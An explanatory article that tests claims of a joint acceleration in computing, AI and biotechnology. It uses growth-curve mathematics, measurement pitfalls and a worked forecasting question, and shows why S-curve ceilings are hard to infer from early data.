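# Forecasting whether AI, computing and biotechnology are speeding up together

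## The claim and the kinds of growth it refers to

Technological forecasting means estimating how fast a technology will improve and when it will reach a given cost or level of performance. Forecasters usually start from past measurements, such as the price of a calculation or the cost of reading a human genome. Many of these measures, especially in computing, have changed by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

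In recent years, several authors, investors and consultancies have claimed that computing, artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology are all on the steep part of their growth at the same time, and that each field speeds up the others. If they are right, plans that assume steady progress in any one field will be inadequate. But proponents mean different things by "steep", and some of these meanings are incompatible.

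### What the proponents assert

The most explicit version of the claim comes from Webb and Jordan (2024), in *The Era of Living Intelligence*, a report from the foresight consultancy that Amy Webb runs. They call the present a "technology supercycle", after the economists' term for a long stretch of strong growth in output, asset prices and employment. They date the last comparable boom to 1982–2001. Economists usually explain such booms with S-curves, in which an industry or product grows quickly, matures and then declines. Webb and Jordan think this theory is now inadequate and describe the supercycle as "exponential in nature". They say it is driven by AI, advanced sensors and bioengineering. The list omits computing as such, so the report only partly supports the claim about computing, AI and biotechnology.

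The quantities in the report grow at very different speeds. Webb and Jordan say the cost of training large language models doubles every nine months. They also expect the number of connected devices to rise from 16.6 billion at the end of 2023 to 37.5 billion within seven years, which is about 12% a year, or a doubling every six years. Both would be exponential growth, but training costs would double about eight times as fast. Patent filings for sensor technology jumped from 2021 to 2022, fell, and then steadied at a higher level, which looks rather like the levelling-off that S-curve theory predicts.

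Webb has a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune 500 companies, private equity firms and investment firms use her methods, according to the Milken Institute's speaker profile, *Amy Webb*. Her firm, Future Today Strategy Group, has since reworded the claim. Its 2026 *Convergence Outlook* describes a "convergence cycle", whose first condition is that general-purpose technologies reach operational scale at the same time. This condition concerns how widely organisations can use a technology. A technology may well reach that scale after its growth has slowed, so evidence for the 2026 version would not show whether the 2024 version is true.

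Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, argues from cost curves. In *The Age of Programmable Biology* (2026), he cites a fall in the price of sequencing a genome from about $100 million in 2001 to roughly $200, adds AI models that predict the effect of a genetic change and editing tools that make dozens of changes at once, and tells the reader to "stack those curves". He gives starting and ending figures only for sequencing. For editing he gives individual achievements (20 edits across 14 genes, in the animals that Colossal Biosciences presents as revived dire wolves), and for the AI models he gives no figures. He published the essay to announce NeoGenesis Capital, an investment fund he co-founded, and he discloses that he is also an investor in Colossal, whose platform the fund backs.

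Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division and therefore also has a stake, estimates in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) that the computation behind leading AI models has grown a trillionfold, from roughly 10¹⁴ operations when he began work in 2010 to over 10²⁶ now. That averages a factor of about 5.6 a year over sixteen years, or a doubling every five months. Two endpoints don't show whether the growth rate rose, fell or stayed the same in between. The essay does compare rates elsewhere. According to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, in *La reflexión de Mustafa Suleyman, jefe de la IA de Microsoft*, he estimates that AI hardware has become 50 times faster at a fixed training job since 2020, where Moore's law would have given a factor of five. This is evidence of growth above an older norm, but only for one job on one class of machine.

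Suleyman's earlier book with Bhaskar, *The Coming Wave* (2023), also covers biology. It places both intelligence and life in a "moment of exponential innovation" and adds that progress in one area accelerates the others. This last point is the strongest part of the convergence claim and the hardest to check, because fields that speed one another up should show rising growth rates, which a single field's curve cannot establish. Deloitte (2024) makes a simpler comparison in a report on biotechnology trends, saying that costs in biotech and genomics are falling faster than digital technology costs did in the 1980s or 1990s. Its evidence is again the price of sequencing a genome.

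Much of this traces back to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the past. He sees "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" and concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

*Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the most cautious account. It uses convergence to mean either a product that combines technologies, such as a brain-computer interface, or a process. The process can be co-evolution, in which technologies develop in tandem and propel each other, or fusion, in which separate bodies of knowledge merge into a new field. None of these definitions includes a growth rate. The chapter does credit AI with speeding up synthetic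 biology, and it cites an experiment at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in which an autonomous system engineered proteins three to six times faster than the university's researchers. Yet it describes the convergence of AI with biotechnology as "just gearing up" and the empirical basis for policy as "arguably still limited". Governments are funding convergence anyway, and Israel plans to spend about $400 million of public money over a decade on a programme that joins biology with engineering and computing.

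### Three curves

The simplest of the curves behind these claims is the exponential, growth at a constant proportional rate:

y = C·exp(kt)

Exponential growth follows the equation y = Ce^(kt), where y is the quantity, C is its starting value, t is the time in years and k is the proportional growth rate per year. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k, so a quantity with k = 0.69 doubles every year and one with k = 0.35 doubles about every two years. For a falling price, k is negative and the halving time is ln 2 / |k|. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln C + kt, a straight line with slope k. Forecasters therefore plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On this scale, a constant growth rate appears as a straight line and a change in the rate appears as a bend.

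Exponential growth is hard to judge intuitively, mostly because so much of it comes in the last few doublings. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising a talk by Kurzweil, gives his example of the Human Genome Project. Sceptics thought at year ten that events had proved them right, but the project finished on its fifteen-year schedule. If the finished share of a project doubles every year and reaches 100% in year 15, it is about 3% in year 10.

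The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, adds a ceiling L:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here y′ is the amount y rises per year. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost exactly that of an exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, k·(1 − y/L), which falls from the start, though at first by too little to detect in noisy measurements. Early data therefore provide almost no information about where the ceiling lies.

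Growth that is faster than exponential has a growth rate that itself rises:

y′ = r(t)·y, with r(t) increasing

The shape of the curve depends on how the growth rate r rises. If r climbs by a fixed amount c each year from a starting value k, then y = C·exp(kt + ct²/2). If r grows exponentially, the result is Kurzweil's version, which climbs extremely fast but, like an ordinary exponential, has a finite value at every date. If r is proportional to y itself, so that y′ = a·y², the solution is y = C/(1 − aCt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(aC). *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's CITP, traces the word to this last kind of case, explaining that the writer Vernor Vinge took "singularity" from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity.

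The table shows one example of each curve. All start at 1 and at first double about once a year. In the faster-than-exponential example, the pace then rises each year by a quarter of a doubling per year. The figure in brackets is the number of doublings since year 0, which is the height of the curve on a logarithmic chart.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
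| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 2 | 4 (2) | 3.9 (2.0) | 5.7 (2.5) |
| 4 | 16 (4) | 14 (3.8) | 64 (6) |
| 6 | 64 (6) | 39 (5.3) | 1,448 (10.5) |
| 8 | 256 (8) | 72 (6.2) | 65,536 (16) |

On a linear chart, all of these curves look like a take-off. The logistic gains 3, 10, 25 and then 33 in successive two-year steps, so a reader who saw it only up to year 8 would think it was still accelerating. In the bracketed figures, however, the exponential adds two doublings at every step and forms a straight line. The faster curve adds 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 doublings and bends upward. The logistic adds 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9 and bends downward throughout.

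A pure exponential has a constant growth rate, so it never speeds up if a speed-up means a lasting rise in that rate. Suleyman's trillionfold increase therefore does not require a speed-up. Exponential growth today is also no argument against S-curves, because the lower part of an S-curve is nearly exponential. To argue against S-curves, Webb and Jordan would need to show a growth rate that holds or rises close to where an S-curve should have begun to flatten, but they do not present such evidence.

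In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil described the long exponential in computing as a series of S-curves, one for each technological paradigm. If each new technology has a ceiling 100 times as high as its predecessor's and a replacement arrives every 6.6 years, the whole sequence doubles once a year on average, even though each technology levels off. If replacements start to take 13 years, the average rate halves. The long exponential therefore depends on new technologies continuing to arrive, which a curve fitted to the current one cannot guarantee.

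### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. The logistic's second derivative is y″ = k·y′·(1 − 2y/L), which is positive while y is below half the ceiling and negative above it. The yearly gains therefore grow until y = L/2 and then shrink. By then the growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, and the headroom (the ratio of the ceiling to the present level) is exactly 2. The logistic in the table passes this point in year 6.6.

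Business writers also use "inflection point" for the moment when growth takes off. Diamandis describes this idea without using the term. He writes that a technology looks "deceptively slow" for years and then "goes exponential", and that biology is entering that curve now. The two senses lead to opposite forecasts, so anyone told that a field is "at an inflection point" has to ask which one the speaker means. A quantity that stands at 50 will reach 97 in five years and never pass 100 if it is at the mathematical inflection point of the logistic in the table. If it has just taken off and now doubles every year, it will reach 1,600 in the same time.

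The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, takes a position between these. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that exponential patterns in nature eventually turn out to be S-curves. He suggests that Kurzweil's "knee", where growth supposedly becomes explosive, is roughly where an S-curve starts to fall away from the matching exponential, and that only about a factor of ten of growth remains from there. That factor depends on how large a shortfall counts as starting to fall away. A logistic curve's percentage shortfall from its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% short at a tenth of its ceiling, which gives his factor of ten. If a 1% shortfall counted, a factor of 100 would remain. Modis's general premise that ceilings always exist is hard to dispute for physical quantities, but it can't be used to estimate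 how near those ceilings are.

### Why an exponential has no bend of its own

A more basic problem with Kurzweil's knee, noted in the blog post *singularity is near* (2005), is that "Exponential curves do not have knees." Shifting an exponential by s years gives C·exp(k(t + s)) = exp(ks)·C·exp(kt), which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Moving along the curve is therefore the same as rescaling the vertical axis, so no stretch of the curve differs in shape from any other.

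The apparent bend in an exponential curve depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its curve on a chart ending at year 10 leaves the bottom tenth of the picture at about year 6.7, and growth seems to take off there. On a chart ending at year 20, the take-off seems to come at year 16.7, and on one ending at year 30, at year 26.7. The apparent bend is always 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. The 2005 post points out that the knee will therefore always seem to have happened recently. It was criticizing Kurzweil's statement that the world was then in the knee of the curve. Diamandis places biology's take-off in the present, 21 years later.

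In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil grants that a network growing from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million follows the same curve as in its earlier doublings, but maintains that the later doublings had far more transformative consequences. This is a reasonable point, and it places the knee where a smooth series crosses a level at which people can do something new with it, rather than in the shape of the curve. A forecaster can state that level in fixed units (a price, a speed, an error rate) and estimate when the series will cross it. Kurzweil adds that forecasters should extend a straight line only when the value is on a logarithmic scale and time is on an ordinary one. If both axes are logarithmic, a rising straight line is a power law, y = C·tⁿ, whose growth rate n/t falls every year, and a forecaster who mistakes it for an exponential will put the crossing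 too early.

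## Writing the claim as a question that can be answered

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting website, include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and tell you definitively whether the answer is yes. "Are computing, AI and biotechnology all on the steep part of their growth?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which measurements count, what "steep" means and how close together in time the three fields have to be.

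### Four versions of the claim

The claim splits into four versions, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. All three fields are growing exponentially now. One field whose series has gone flat, or bends downward on a logarithmic scale, refutes this.
2. Each field has also sped up. One field whose growth rate has stayed the same or fallen refutes this, however fast the field is growing.
3. The speed-ups began within the same three years. Two break dates (the dates when growth rates changed) more than three years apart refute this, even if all three fields did speed up.
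4. The speed-ups have a common cause. Evidence that each had its own cause refutes this, and so does evidence that the supposed cause arrived after the speed-up.

A consistent forecaster cannot give a later version a higher probability than an earlier one. Proponents often give evidence for version 1, such as a steep cost curve, but draw conclusions that require version 4.

Existing data already support some versions of the claim and contradict others. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That fits version 1 and contradicts version 2. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of DNA sequencing suddenly began falling faster in January 2008, when sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. Epoch AI finds that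 the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Sequencing and AI both sped up, but sixteen years apart, so these two series contradict version 3.

To defend version 4, a proponent has to name the cause. One candidate is faster growth in computing power, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found evidence against it in a recent eleven-week examination of internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in developing them. METR calls the 80% very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that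 METR considered most useful. If AI is the common cause instead, biology should have sped up after AI did, and most in the work where biologists use AI.

### What different measures can show

Each version also depends on what "growth" measures. The table gives examples of four kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Computing | AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spending on chip factories | Computing power used in training | Research spending |
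| Price | Cost per operation | Cost of completing a fixed task | Cost per DNA base read |
| Performance | Transistors per chip | Time horizon, the length of task a system can complete | Number of gene edits made at once |
| Output | Productivity of firms that use computers | Productivity of firms that use AI | Medicines approved |

Inputs measure effort, and they can grow quickly because budgets are growing, even when the technology changes little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip each year. Their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.35-fold, and bigger budgets account for roughly two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The same series is a performance measure for computing and an input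 for AI, so a forecaster who includes it in both fields counts it twice.

Prices show what a fixed budget can buy. They are a better guide to the technology than spending, but they also fall when competition reduces profit margins. Performance measures are closest to what most people mean by technical progress, though they don't show whether anyone benefits.

Outputs are what people usually care about, and fast growth in an input need not reach them. Suppose a technology makes a share s of some job f times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then speeds up by

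1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

If s is one half, a tenfold gain on that half speeds up the job 1.8-fold, a hundredfold gain speeds it up 1.98-fold, and no gain can take it past 2. Commenters on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa reach the same limit for software, where faster coding can at most double output if the other half of the work can't be sped up. If f doubles every year, the formula gives exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1/(1 − s), so exponential growth in one step of a process can produce an S-curve in its result when other steps don't speed up. Cheaper sequencing, for example, doesn't shorten the years that patients spend in a clinical trial.

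Outputs are also hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a follow-up, some developers and tasks dropped out of the sample, and METR (2026) warned that the true gain could be much higher among those missing. A flat output series is therefore weak evidence that the technology behind it hasn't sped up.

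### Choices that settle the answer in advance

Even within one kind of measure, whether a forecaster finds acceleration often depends on which series they choose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted later data. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had sped up. The fourth measure, built from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train their models. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, so it is a weak test for a change in trend. The choice of series matters for hardware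 too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The start date can matter as much. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch AI gave a doubling time of nine months, counting from 2024. The later figure leaves out the surge of 2023, so the two figures alone don't show that growth slowed during 2026. Similarly, a series on sequencing costs that starts in 2008 begins with a collapse, while one that starts in 2012 begins with the levelling-off described in Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, when costs rose for the first time on record.

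Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose detecting a speed-up in AI by quantifying progress, determining a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. The baseline has to stay fixed. If a growth rate rises by 20% every year and the forecaster compares each year only with the year before, the ratio stays at 1.2 and never reaches a threshold of 1.5. Comparing each year with the first instead gives a ratio above 1.5 after three years. A fixed baseline can still mislead if it covers an unusual period. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

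A price forecast has to specify whose costs count and which year's money they are in. NHGRI's figures are in current dollars and cover the cost of producing sequence data, including labour, equipment and overheads, but not most of the later analysis. Inflation of 3% a year hardly matters for a price that halves every year, but it accounts for most of the inflation-adjusted fall in a price that drops 2% a year in current dollars.

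Mixing two definitions of cost can create a false speedup. DataHub, a site that publishes data sets, reports that NHGRI's cost per genome fell from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, halving about every 14 months on average. It also reports that the sequencing company Illumina reached $200 a year later. Joining the two figures gives a halving time of under nine months, so sequencing seems to have sped up by about 1.7 times. But NHGRI's figure is a full production cost and Illumina's comes from a company that sells sequencing machines, so they may not cover the same things, and the apparent speedup may come entirely from the change in accounting. Diamandis's cost curve also ends at roughly $200.

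The leading edge of a field and its average can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. A total can also speed up when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same happens with any sum of exponentials that have different growth rates, so a speed-up in a total doesn't show that any part of it has sped up.

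Where the leading edge of AI appears to be depends on whether one can see unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that AI made a single jump and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

### Why a percentage score must flatten

Many AI results are percentages of questions answered correctly, and these can't exceed 100. The statistical model that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index gives the chance of a correct answer as

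p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises by the same amount every year, p follows a logistic curve over time. With a = 1, a model four units below the question's difficulty has a 2% chance of answering correctly. Two units below, the chance is 12%. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% two units above and 98% four units above. Ability rises by two units at each step, but the score gains about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. If ability sped up, the score would simply reach its ceiling sooner.

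A whole test averages many such questions, and models learn to answer the easy ones first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that fewer and fewer questions then separate one model from another. A test can also be too hard to separate models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

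An S-curve in test scores isn't evidence that AI progress follows an S-curve, because scores can't exceed 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits logistic curves, which are S-shaped, to the best scores on several tests. The curves level off at 94% on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and 92% on GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). On HumanEval (a programming test), the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

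Converting a score into odds, p/(1 − p), removes the bend for a single question, because the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b), rises in a straight line with ability. The conversion is unreliable near the maximum score of a real test. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky guess could raise the score from 98 to 99, which roughly doubles the odds. A measure without a fixed maximum, such as the time horizon or the ECI, is a better choice.

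### A complete question for version 3

The question below covers 2024 to 2026 because proponents say the steep phase is happening now.

> Did computing, AI and biotechnology each begin a lasting speed-up between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2026? Forecasts close on 31 March 2027. The question resolves on 30 June 2029, using data up to 31 December 2028. It resolves Yes if all three series pass the test in rule 3, and No if any fails.

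1. The computing series is the average performance per chip, for calculations with 16-bit numbers, of the ten fastest AI supercomputers to start operating in each year, from Epoch AI's GPU Clusters data file. The AI series is the highest ECI score so far among publicly available models. The biotechnology series is NHGRI's cost of sequencing a million DNA bases, in 2024 dollars.
2. For computing and biotechnology, the judge takes logarithms. ECI points stay as they are, because the index has no fixed maximum and Epoch AI already measures its growth in points per year. The judge then fits two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting break date. The data start in 2019, or in 2022 for the ECI.
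3. A series passes if its break date falls in the window and its growth rate after the break is at least 1.5 times the rate before it. For sequencing, this means the rate at which the cost falls. In the two logarithmic series, the rate must also rise by at least 0.1 a year.
4. The judge uses the latest edition of each series for the whole period and never joins two editions or two definitions.
5. If a series has no data after 30 June 2028, the judge uses a successor that its publisher has named, provided the successor covers the whole period. For sequencing, if there is no such successor, the judge uses the lowest US list price of sequencing supplies per million bases, from a yearly table that the question's author compiles back to 2019 and publishes before forecasting opens. If a series still lacks data and no other series has failed, the question is void.
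6. The author names the judge before forecasting opens.

The threshold of 1.5 is a judgement, and it can affect the result. According to Epoch AI, the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9, so AI would pass if that pace lasted. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40% in October 2024, which would fail. The rules therefore don't allow the time horizon to replace the ECI. However, the baseline relies on ECI estimates from before 2023, which are highly uncertain. Performance per chip in leading supercomputers has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so computing would need to reach about twofold a year to pass.

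The extra condition in rule 3 guards against what Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls "trivial pathways", ways for a question to resolve Yes without the event its author had in mind. For example, if sequencing costs had been falling by 1% a year and began to fall by 2%, the rate would have doubled, but the change would be too small to count as a revolution.

Rule 5 will probably decide the biotechnology part. NHGRI said it planned regular updates to its sequencing cost figures, but its page dates from May 2023. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026) republishes the figures. In July 2026 its data ended in 2022, and it listed the next update for August 2026. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8%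 of its questions. When an expert checked 100 of the paper's own AI-written questions, three needed annulling because the data were unavailable. In one of those cases, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Resolving a question as No because data are missing would treat the gap as evidence that growth hadn't changed.

A forecasting question needs a judge because even careful wording leaves room for dispute. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

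## Telling an exponential from the early part of an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential, so a field can satisfy version 1 of the claim today and still flatten within a couple of years. Anyone extending a trend to 2029 has to decide whether it is an exponential or an S-curve, and past data help with this much less than most people expect.

### How slowly the bend appears

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling grows at a rate of k(1 − f), so at 10% of the ceiling it has lost only a tenth of its initial speed k. The time left before the inflection point is

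ln((1 − f)/f) / k

If the quantity started out doubling every four months, k is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08 per year. At f = 0.1, the time left is ln 9 / 2.08, or about 1.06 years (13 months). The table repeats this calculation for other points on that curve.

| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Months to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 27 |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17 |
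| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 |
| 20% | 5.0 months | 8 |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

Growing from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes 14 months, during which the doubling time lengthens by only 12 days. Few data series are precise enough to show such a small change. For example, Epoch AI's two doubling times for AI computing capacity differ by two months.

A forecaster who measures the growth rate when the curve is at 10% of its ceiling, and assumes that rate will continue, will do reasonably well at first. After thirteen months, the forecast is 72% of the ceiling and the true figure is 50%. After another thirteen months, the forecast is more than five times the ceiling and nearly six times the true figure, which is 90% of the ceiling.

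The blog post *Distinguishing logistic curves* illustrates the problem by plotting the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), whose ceiling is 1, as far as its inflection point at x = 0. Beside it runs the exponential 0.51·exp(0.69x), which never bends. Between x = −5 and x = 0 the two are never more than 0.018 apart. When the post stops the logistic at a quarter of its ceiling and compares it with 0.64·exp(0.85x), the largest gap over the same range is under 0.004. (The post prints −0.48 for the quarter-height point, which is minus the base-10 logarithm of 3. The correct value is −ln 3, about −1.10.)

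The first pair is easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale. At x = −5 the exponential is 2.4 times as high as the logistic, although the gap is under 0.01. The logistic's slope on that scale also falls from 0.99 there to 0.5 at the inflection point, while the exponential's stays at 0.69. This change in slope will be visible if each measurement is wrong by a few per cent of its own value. But if each is wrong by a fixed amount, such as 0.02, the errors will hide the difference at low values, where the curves differ most in proportion.

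### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Seeing that growth has slowed a little is still a long way from knowing where it will stop. In principle, three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, because it has three unknowns: the initial growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point. The reciprocal of a logistic, u = 1/y, falls exponentially towards 1/L. For three measurements at equal intervals this gives

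1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

The logistic in the opening section's table of three curves starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and reaches 1.980 after one year and 3.883 after two. With exact values, the formula returns a ceiling of 100. It returns 49 if the last measurement is 1% too low. If that measurement is 1% too high, the three points rise slightly faster than an exponential, so there is no ceiling.

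More flexible S-curves behave in the same way. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* proves that perfect data would fix the ceiling even of a generalised logistic with a fourth unknown. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, the fullest treatment of the subject ("sigmoid" is the general word for an S-curve), show that for some S-curves even perfect data would not be enough. They write any S-curve as

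y′ = k·H(y)·y

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic, H is 1 − y/L, so the damping begins at once and grows in step with y. A real process need not work like that. If H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), there is no damping until y reaches half the ceiling, and up to that point y is a pure exponential. Two such curves, one with a ceiling of 1 and the other with a ceiling of 5, coincide exactly until the first reaches 0.5. Infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then could not separate them.

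Early data can easily lack any information about when growth will slow or where it will stop. Marketing theory divides the buyers of a new product into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. If the early groups decide differently from the late ones, sales to the early groups contain no information about the slowdown or the final level of sales. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point with two simulated epidemics, each in a population where 10% of people differ from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. The two epidemics have different settings, but their case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. A forecaster with only the first 18 days of data should have made the same forecast for both.

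When growth is logistic, early measurements depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling, and after the inflection point this reverses. Early data can therefore at best put a lower bound on the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports an example with simulated clusters of tumour cells, in which 22 measurements over the first five days showed only that the maximum size was larger than the sizes already observed.

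In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), the applied mathematician John D. Cook tested whether standard software could recover the ceiling of a logistic curve from early data. The curve had a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at t = 0. He took 16 random points between t = −5 and t = −2 and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The software failed to converge on an answer, and failed again with points up to t = 0. With points up to t = 2, where the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, repeated runs gave estimates from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to t = 3, where it has reached 95%, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

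Cook's errors are large compared with the early part of the curve, which rises only from 0.007 to 0.12 between t = −5 and t = −2. Smaller errors would have helped, but adding more points with errors of the same size hardly does. One reader simulated 10,000 early observations and recovered the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling and the inflection date were still poorly determined. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* refits an S-curve as noisy points arrive one at a time. The fit is still wrong after more than 40 points, well into the middle stretch where growth is nearly a straight line. It settles on the correct curve only when the data begin to level off.

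Cook and Crozier both knew which kind of curve had produced their data, but a forecaster usually has to choose one. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at 50% of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, also a common S-curve, reaches it at 37%. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then tested model selection on artificial data, where they knew the correct model, and found that how well a model fitted past data was an inadequate guide to whether it was correct. Identifying the class was easier than identifying the best model. They recommended combining forecasts from several models, which tended to be more accurate than individual forecasts. Combining keeps a forecaster from relying on a single wrong curve, but it can't determine the ceiling, because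 every model is fitted to the same early data.

### Forecasts that put the bend in the present

A forecaster can't average out these errors, because they don't fall evenly on both sides. In the three-point example, a slightly low measurement produced a ceiling that was far too low, and a slightly high one produced no ceiling. A forecaster who throws away the fits without a ceiling keeps mostly the ones that put the end of growth too early.

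Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which individual agents infect one another, and refitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak went on. The true inflection point came at about day 20. Until then, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast, so forecasters on day 10 and day 15 would both have expected daily new cases to peak at any moment. Similarly, the knee Kurzweil describes in exponential growth always seems to have just happened.

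The fitted ceilings tended towards twice the current level, because a logistic fit that puts the inflection point in the present always gives that ceiling. True ceilings are often much higher, so *Sigmoids behaving badly* recommends treating any ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. This advice assumes that damping grows at least in proportion to the level. If a process slows sharply at the very start, the fitted ceiling would be an upper bound instead. Modis, the critic of Kurzweil, similarly fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling.

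Real epidemics have misled forecasters in the same way. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the second wave reached its turning point on 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructs the estimates a forecaster would have made of the wave's final size as the data came in. On 25 May the estimate was 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later it was 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249, just outside the first range. According to the study, forecasters could have detected the outbreak's three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened.

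Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed COVID-19 forecast from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million total infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the true count was at least ten times as high. Government failures and new waves explain part of the error, but they add that forecasts of this kind were consistently too low and predicted that outbreaks would end sooner than they did. Logistic curves had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect, which may have encouraged people to trust them.

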